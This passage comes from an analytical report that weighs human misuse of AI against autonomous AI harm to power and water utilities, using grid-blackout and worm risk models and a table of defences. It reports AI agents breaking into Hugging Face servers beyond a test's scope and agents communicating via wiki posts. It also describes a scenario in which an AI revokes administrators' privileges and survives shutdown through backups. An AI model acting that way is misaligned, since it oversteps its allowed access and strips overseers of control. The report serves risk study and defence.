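| Project Watershed 250 | Free services for Texas water utilities; number not specified | No results reported |
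| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | About $10 million; up to 500 utilities | None reported; over 100 served by Dragos' earlier programme |
| Anthropic's programme for governments | Up to $15 million in credits | First participants named |

Older and less ambitious programmes have produced more results. The US Department of Agriculture completed a year-long pilot in 2025 that added cybersecurity to its existing visits to rural water utilities. The pilot included 24 full assessments and nearly 300 direct contacts with utilities, according to *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute. Utilities were most willing to take part when someone came in person and used plain language. FDD also describes a two-year effort that recruited nearly 450 volunteer experts to work with utilities in seven states.

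These figures count visits and volunteers, but an assessment doesn't protect a utility until the utility acts on it. Programmes would be easier to compare if each published how many exposed controllers it found, how many it took off the internet, and how many were still off six months later. The last number matters because a contractor can reconnect a modem during a later repair.

### Old equipment and the long run

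Anthropic hopes that Glasswing will lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders". This is most plausible for new software, because a manufacturer can search its code with an AI model and remove every flaw the model finds before selling the product. An attacker who later runs the same model on the product should find little. The manufacturer also has the source code and can repair a flaw once for all its customers, after which an attacker has to find a new one.

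That advantage depends on the manufacturer having a model at least as good as the attacker's, and on customers installing the repairs. Models keep improving, so a product that passed a search in 2026 may still contain flaws that a 2028 model can find. The manufacturer would have to keep searching for as long as customers use the product, which for a PLC can mean twenty years. Most of the controllers affected in the French supermarket attack were old models that their maker no longer updated. Finding a new flaw in such a device helps only an attacker, unless the device's owner replaces it or restricts access to it.

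If controllers last twenty years and utilities replace them at an even pace, three quarters of today's controllers will still be in use in five years. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter from August in which OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 others warned that defenders had only months to prepare. Many of the signatories sell AI or security services, so they benefit from urgency. But even if their estimate is off by several years, attackers will have strong models long before utilities have replaced their old equipment.

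Some measurements suggest that attackers are already ahead. NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week* reproduces a social media post in which Nicole Perlroth, a writer on cybersecurity, claims that attackers now exploit flaws an average of seven days before a fix exists. A few very early attacks could produce that average even if most attacks came after the fix. For example, if attackers exploited four flaws ten days after the fix and a fifth 75 days before it, the average would be seven days before the fix, but prompt patching would have stopped four of the five attacks. A social media post is also weak evidence for such an important figure.

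Most attackers don't need unknown flaws. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins points out in Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, which relays a Financial Times analysis, that criminals won't pay to find one if they can trick somebody into giving up a password. The July attackers used controllers with weak passwords or none. Neither better methods of finding flaws nor perfect patching would have stopped them.

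Utilities with old equipment can make basic repairs, such as taking a controller off the internet and setting a password, without waiting for a new model or a yearly shutdown, and AI can help find the forgotten devices. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, told the Financial Times that defenders can win but that he doesn't expect them to. His company may benefit commercially from this pessimism, but the record of the aid programmes so far gives little reason to dismiss it. AI will probably help defenders more than attackers where owners can update or replace their equipment quickly. At small utilities, it is likely to help attackers more for years unless someone pays for technicians as well as AI models.

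## Weighing human misuse against autonomous AI behaviour

A government or utility that can't pay for every defence has to divide its spending between protection against people who misuse AI and protection against AI systems that cause harm nobody asked for. One scenario cited in this debate is an AI-enabled attack that leaves 100 million Americans without power and costs $100 billion. It comes from a study of misuse, whose conclusion is more cautious than some articles that repeat the scenario.

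### The $100 billion blackout

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a report by the research non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), assumes a loss of $100 billion and works backwards to the attack that would cause it, a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. GovAI doesn't predict that this will happen. Snyder's newsletter piece *Time To Get Prepared?* repeats the figures under a title that warns of a blackout "At Any Moment".

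The loss is $1,000 per person, or about $140 a day. American economic output is roughly $240 per person per day, so the estimate implies that a blackout wipes out somewhat more than half of normal output, which seems reasonable. In an older scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, described in Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*, 93 million people lose power and the loss is up to $1 trillion, about ten times as much per person. The difference probably comes mostly from how long the power stays off and how the economists count lost business.

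GovAI calls its scenario four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. The 2015 Ukrainian blackout can be used as a rough check on that figure. If each of the 225,000 customers represented 2.5 people and the power was off for four hours, Ukrainians lost about 2.25 million person-hours of electricity. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 7,500 times as many.

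### What the attackers would have to do

GovAI examined two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, such as large transformers, which can take years to replace, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Or they could trigger a cascade, in which each failure overloads the next part of the grid, and then keep the power off.

For a blackout to cost $100 billion, attackers would have to trigger a cascading failure and then keep sabotaging the recovery for days while crews restored equipment by hand. In August 2003, a cascading failure not caused by an attack cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Most had power again within two days, and estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

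GovAI found no single narrow technical obstacle on either route. The main constraint is the capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The attackers of Ukraine's grid in 2015 began reconnaissance about six months in advance and struck their targets within 30 minutes of one another, according to Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*. At six months per target, a single team would need 50 years for 100 American targets. The attacker would need many teams, or AI agents that could do their work.

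All of those intrusions would also have to stay hidden until the day of the attack. If each target had a 5% chance of discovering the intruder in time, the chance that none of the 100 did would be about 0.6% (0.95^100). But a discovery at one utility protects the other 99 only if that utility warns them and they know what to look for. An older Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) memo described such sharing across the industry as in its infancy. It also put a low probability on security measures stopping a determined and capable attacker.

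If AI made each attack a little more reliable, it could greatly increase the chance that the whole plan works. Suppose an attacker goes after 50 targets and needs to disable 40. Raising the chance of success at each target from 60% to 80% raises the plan's chance of success from about 0.2% to about 58%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but an attacker who meets the same product everywhere will tend to succeed or fail everywhere. AI would also have to help coordinate the attacks. The published laboratory tests cover one network at a time, and the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face worked mainly on one target.

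GovAI also asks who would want to launch such an attack. The most capable states may already be able to, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside wartime. It is unclear whether better tools would change the risk from these states. AI that let much less skilled attackers do the same would probably create more serious dangers in other fields. GovAI therefore considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for expensive safeguards designed only for it.

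The argument about retaliation has two weak points. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) notes that terrorist groups and other small non-state attackers may have less to fear from retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace. If victims can't tell who attacked them, the threat of retaliation also deters states less.

GovAI considers attacks that cause $10 billion in damage "qualitatively easier" than larger ones. If a blackout costs $1,000 per person per week, $10 billion is equivalent to 10 million people losing power for a week or 70 million for a day. An attack on 10 million people needs fewer targets, and a one-day blackout doesn't require days of sabotage. A smaller attack is also less likely to start a war. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a model in which a leading state's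 hackers cut off about a million customers of a large American utility, aiming to cause billions in losses without provoking unequivocal retaliation. Easier attacks aren't necessarily likelier, but in this case attackers also have a motive to keep them smaller, and GovAI thinks $10 billion may be the more useful threshold for deciding when an AI model needs extra safeguards.

Cyberattacks on power grids appear to have done limited damage so far. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several blackouts and found that those caused by cyberattack had been less severe and easier to remedy than people feared. McDonnell (2026) reports in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the United States has not had a large-scale breach of its grid, although a senior energy official told him that the attack surface was growing.

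### Four numbers

To compare misuse with autonomous behaviour, an analyst needs to know how often harmful attempts occur, how many of them the defences stop and how much each success costs. Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a similar division into threat, vulnerability and consequence. For misuse, the analyst also needs the uplift, because people attacked utilities before they had AI. In this invented example, AI leads to more attempts and helps more of them succeed:

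| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 160 |
| Share that defences stop | 50% | 60% |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 64 |
| Loss per success | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $50 million | $32 million |

AI adds $18 million a year here, even if the attackers used it in all 100 successful attacks. Blaming AI for the whole $50 million would overstate its effect almost threefold. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts over several rounds, comes close to this mistake by saying that damage from attacks involving AI already far exceeds the study's catastrophic level of $20 billion a year. Even if that is right, this is the damage done by attackers who have AI, and many of them would have done much of it without it.

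Harm from autonomous AI can mostly be counted in full, because it would not have happened without the AI. For example, OpenAI's agents would not have attacked Hugging Face if nobody had run them. The exception is an agent that takes over a person's job, since the person would also have made mistakes.

### A ranking that depends on a guess

Suppose a runaway agent has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, while people using AI cause the 100 incidents of $0.5 million each. The expected yearly losses are $100 million and $50 million, so the runaway agent looks twice as bad. These numbers are also invented, and changing the first one tenfold in either direction changes the answer:

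| Yearly chance of the $100 billion loss | Expected loss from the agent | Expected loss from misuse | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $50 million | The agent, 20 times |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $50 million | The agent, twice |
| 0.01% | $10 million | $50 million | Misuse, 5 times |

The two are equal at an annual probability of 0.05%, or one such loss every 2,000 years on average. If the analyst counts only the $18 million of misuse that AI adds, the break-even probability falls to 0.018%.

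Nobody has measured this probability or can work it out from the historical record. If the yearly chance were 1%, there would still be an 82% chance of seeing no such disaster in 20 years. At 0.1% the figure is 98%, and at 0.01% it is 99.8%, so 20 years without one would be unsurprising at any of these rates. Showing from the record alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a disaster and with unchanged technology.

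The misuse figure is also less reliable than it looks, because an average of $0.5 million hides the rare expensive cases. CSIS's *Who Pays?* puts the costs of one data breach at the credit company Equifax at $221.5 million in the short term, at least $575 million in settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. The total is about $1.8 billion, equal to the cost of about 3,600 average incidents in the example.

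Human misuse and autonomous AI behaviour can each cause both frequent small losses and rare large ones. For example, the $100 billion attack GovAI describes is misuse, while an agent that mislabels a work order is a small autonomous failure. A $100 billion disaster once in a thousand years has the same expected annual loss as losing $100 million every year. But a country can absorb the smaller yearly loss without much trouble, so there are good reasons to give the disaster extra weight.

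### Those who worry most about human attackers

Robert Lee of Dragos thinks that talk of AI acting entirely by itself distracts people from attacks already under way. In a Financial Times analysis that Adevărul summarises, he says he agrees with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people will die, but for different reasons. The Russian groups that attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 have collected years of data about such operations, and Lee expects them to feed it into a model and prepare larger attacks. He also recalls a 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety systems, which could have caused a major accident if the malware hadn't unexpectedly shut the plant down. He thinks criminals can now acquire abilities that once belonged to intelligence services.

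Charl van der Walt, who leads security research at Orange Cyberdefense, argues that AI exposes security problems rather than creating them. He bases his view on his team's counts of cyber extortion incidents, which rose from about 1,500 in 2020 to 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. AI played no part in some of these incidents, and none that the team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI.

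His counts show little sign of a sudden change. From 2020 to 2025, incidents rose by an average of 36% a year. If the rest of 2026 continues at the pace of its first nine months, the year will have about 10,000 incidents, 41% more than 2025. AI might have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed, but the counts can't confirm this. They also cover extortion in general, most of which doesn't affect physical equipment such as pumps or breakers.

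The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, finds strong evidence that criminals and state-backed attackers use AI in their operations. It describes any AI-driven increase in the overall scale and severity of attacks as uncertain, because cause and effect are hard to establish. The report covers cyberattacks under malicious use and covers loss of control in a separate chapter, so it doesn't rank one against the other.

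### Those who worry most about AI escaping control

IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that Amodei warned in November 2026 that rogue agents could take over the internet, and connects the warning to the incident at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has argued for several years that a system with almost any goal has a reason to seek more control, because control makes most goals easier to reach. If such a system also became more capable than its supervisors, they might be unable to take back control.

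The Hugging Face breach is some evidence for the first half of Hinton's argument, since the agents, trying to pass a test, took over servers that nobody had offered them. It is much weaker evidence for the second half, because the agents didn't have to keep those servers for months while people tried to remove them, as a takeover of the internet would require.

Part of the disagreement comes from the different evidence each side sees. Lee and van der Walt work with the victims of break-ins, and the intruders they find are people. AI developers test models that the public can't use yet, often with the safeguards off, so they see behaviour that hasn't reached a utility. Lee and van der Walt are also mainly describing the present, while Hinton and Amodei are mainly describing what more capable systems could do, so both groups could be right. Each side also has a commercial interest in selling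 either security services or AI models that seem more impressive when they are dangerous.

Some people expect an AI disaster without specifying whether human misuse or autonomous behaviour would cause it. Many in the AI industry expect a major event within six to twelve months, according to an Axios report reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). It could begin with a swarm of agents breaking out of a test or with a person misusing a public model. OpenAI told Axios that it rehearses such scenarios but doesn't treat them as inevitable. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, thinks AI-powered attacks on power or water are plausible within a year and advises people to prepare for two weeks of disruption. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* rightly calls the one-year timescale a prediction, not an established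 forecast.

### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reject the idea that AI is about to escape human control. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and to keep people in charge through familiar means such as audits and limits on access. They would rather counter misuse by strengthening the likely targets than by trying to build models that nobody can misuse.

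Utilities match this description fairly well, since most language models in control rooms are still being tested. Slow adoption protects a utility from its own AI, but other people can still use AI to attack it.

Some specialists were also relaxed about the danger before the models of 2026 appeared. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of GovAI pointed out that the 2017 malware NotPetya, perhaps the costliest cyberattack ever, caused about $10 billion in damage, and that most very large attacks cost hundreds of millions. Bruce Schneier expected defenders to gain in the long run, though he called the interim "kind of scary". Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, objected that there is no data on a technology nobody has used before, so people may feel safer than they are. The argument from past damage now looks weakest, because it assumes that future attackers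 will have about the same abilities as past ones. Halstead later studied what would happen if that assumption were wrong.

### What the risk models measure

Worms are malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) models worms that destroy or lock data, like NotPetya and WannaCry in 2017. WannaCry disrupted hospitals, banks and factories in more than 150 countries. Such a worm needs what the paper calls an elite exploit, a way into widely used software that works without any action by the user and gives extensive control. The 2017 attackers didn't have to develop one, because somebody had leaked exploits made by the NSA.

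The main difficulty in GovAI's grid scenario is coordinating attacks on hundreds of targets. A worm removes that difficulty by copying itself to them, so the remaining work is much easier once somebody has the exploit. Halstead and Righetti also think many people would be willing to use a worm, since individual hackers regularly released them between 1998 and 2005, before security improved.

One study divided the risk of a major worm into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage caused, and surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with good track records. Respondents first assumed no further progress in AI. They then assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months, and that anyone could download the model without safeguards. In the second scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause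 at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. In the risk model, the expected damage from the first major worm rose by roughly $1–10 billion a year.

Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and they disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to release a worm. They answered before Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos. The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed ability in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative.

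*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the damage autonomous AI behaviour could do by comparing imagined scenarios with real disasters. In one scenario, an AI revokes administrators' privileges and keeps optimising while essential functions break down. People try to take it offline, but copies survive in backups. The playbook bases its cost estimate for this scenario on what Hurricane Maria would have cost if it had hit the whole United States. Maria did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, equal to 87% of the island's yearly output.

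American output is about $30 trillion a year, so the same share of it would be $26 trillion. At a yearly chance of about one in 500,000, the expected loss would match the $50 million of misuse in the example above. Comparing the scenario with a milder disaster would make the matching chance much higher. The playbook's price is therefore weak evidence on whether autonomous AI is the greater danger, because it depends on the choice of hurricane and comes without a measured probability.

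The worm study covers only misuse, and the playbook covers only loss of control. Halstead and Righetti estimate expected yearly losses, while the playbook estimates the cost of scenarios, assuming they happen, so subtracting one set of figures from the other would be meaningless. A fair comparison would require asking the same people about both risks, over the same period and in the same units, with separate questions about probability and damage.

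### What the records leave out

Evidence about past attacks quickly goes out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated in February that AI systems couldn't yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Van der Walt's finding is newer, but he studied extortion, so an agent that escapes from a test would not appear in his data. In November, YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026) reported that Google had found an AI system turning security patches into working attacks unaided. The outlet is little known and the claim needs confirmation, but if it is true, AI has automated one of the harder parts of an attack.

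Public reporting is also uneven. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who helped stop WannaCry, told the Financial Times that major powers save their best tools for later, so outsiders see only what those powers choose to use. Small utilities may not notice an intrusion, or may not report it. Outside researchers revealed some activity by AI agents. According to Machine's *System shocks* (2026), they counted 18,000 posts on a German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the site to communicate.

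*System shocks* also describes two acts of physical sabotage against the German power grid that occurred just before the wiki story broke. The people who carried them out used fairly primitive methods and no AI. Comparing human misuse of AI with autonomous AI behaviour can lead a utility to overlook attackers like these.

Investigators also have trouble establishing intent, as Hugging Face did. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes a hypothetical national blackout in 2030 in which the government doesn't know who is responsible or why. Officials would probably be just as uncertain in the first hours of a real emergency, and the people restoring power could not wait for them to find out.

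### Incidents that belong to both classes

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that an agent's digital environment can exploit its weaknesses and lead it to act in unintended ways. A person intended the harm if an attacker planted the trap, as with a hijacked maintenance assistant, but not if the agent simply misread a badly written web page.

An attack can also spread further than its author intended. NotPetya, which did not involve AI, was designed to confine the damage to Ukraine but caused severe harm around the world. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that his reasonable worst case is an accidental, runaway attack with an AI component, like a more powerful WannaCry or NotPetya. He doubts that it would be fully automated. Former American officials in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) tended to think that accidental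 escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Martin's scenario, in which human misuse leads to an attack that no one controls, seems more plausible than either an AI that does exactly what its user intends or one that starts a war by itself.

The way investigators classify mixed cases can change the statistics. Suppose that 70 of 100 incidents are clearly misuse, 10 are clearly autonomous and 20 are mixed. The autonomous share is 10% if investigators count every mixed case as misuse, and 30% if they count them all as autonomous. It would be better for investigators to record separately who set the goal, who chose the target and who could have stopped the action. At Monterrey, the attacker set the goal, Claude proposed the gateway as a target, and the attacker could have stopped the password guesses.

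### Which defences work against which risk

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides an AI-enabled attack into the use of the model, the initial harm and the wider impact. In a blackout, these would be breaking into the control room, opening the breakers, and the hospitals and shops that then lose power. Most defences that work on only one class of risk act on the use of the model:

| Defence | Against misuse | Against autonomous harm |
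|---|---|---|
| Account bans and screening of requests | Yes, for models the developer hosts | Little |
| Retaliation and prosecution | Yes, if investigators can trace the attack | Not on the agent, though liability may make its developer more careful |
| Sealed test environments with live monitoring | Little | Yes |
| Training a model to stop when a task is impossible or out of scope | Some, through refusals | Yes |
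| Narrow permissions for a utility's own agent | Yes, if an outsider hijacks it | Yes |
| Passwords, segmentation, controllers off the internet | Yes | Yes |
| Physical limits and interlocks | Yes | Yes |
| Manual operation, backups and spare equipment | Yes | Yes |

Halstead and Righetti's survey also covered two policies against worms. One kept the model on the developer's servers with safeguards, and the other gave vetted defenders access four months before anyone could download it. The median respondent thought each would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. They expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, and several doubted that four months would be long enough.

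Legislators have also proposed a compulsory kill switch for advanced AI. It could stop a runaway agent if the developer hosts the model, but it would not affect copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Experts quoted by Axios questioned whether anyone could switch off every AI system.

A utility can do a lot to protect itself without deciding which risk is larger. A float switch that cuts power to a pump works the same way whether the command came from a criminal, a hijacked AI assistant or a malfunctioning AI agent. Which risk is larger matters more to AI companies and governments, which have to divide money and staff between catching malicious users and containing AI models.

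Some defences reduce one risk but increase the other. A utility could let an AI agent disconnect equipment as soon as it detects an intruder. That would help against attackers who move faster than people can respond, but a false alarm could shut down a healthy pump, and an attacker could trigger false alarms on purpose. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, sees a related danger where AI carries out attacks, detects them and informs the people who decide how to respond. A sensible compromise is to let the agent isolate office computers immediately, where a mistake means a few hours of lost work, but require an operator's approval before it acts on a pump or breaker.
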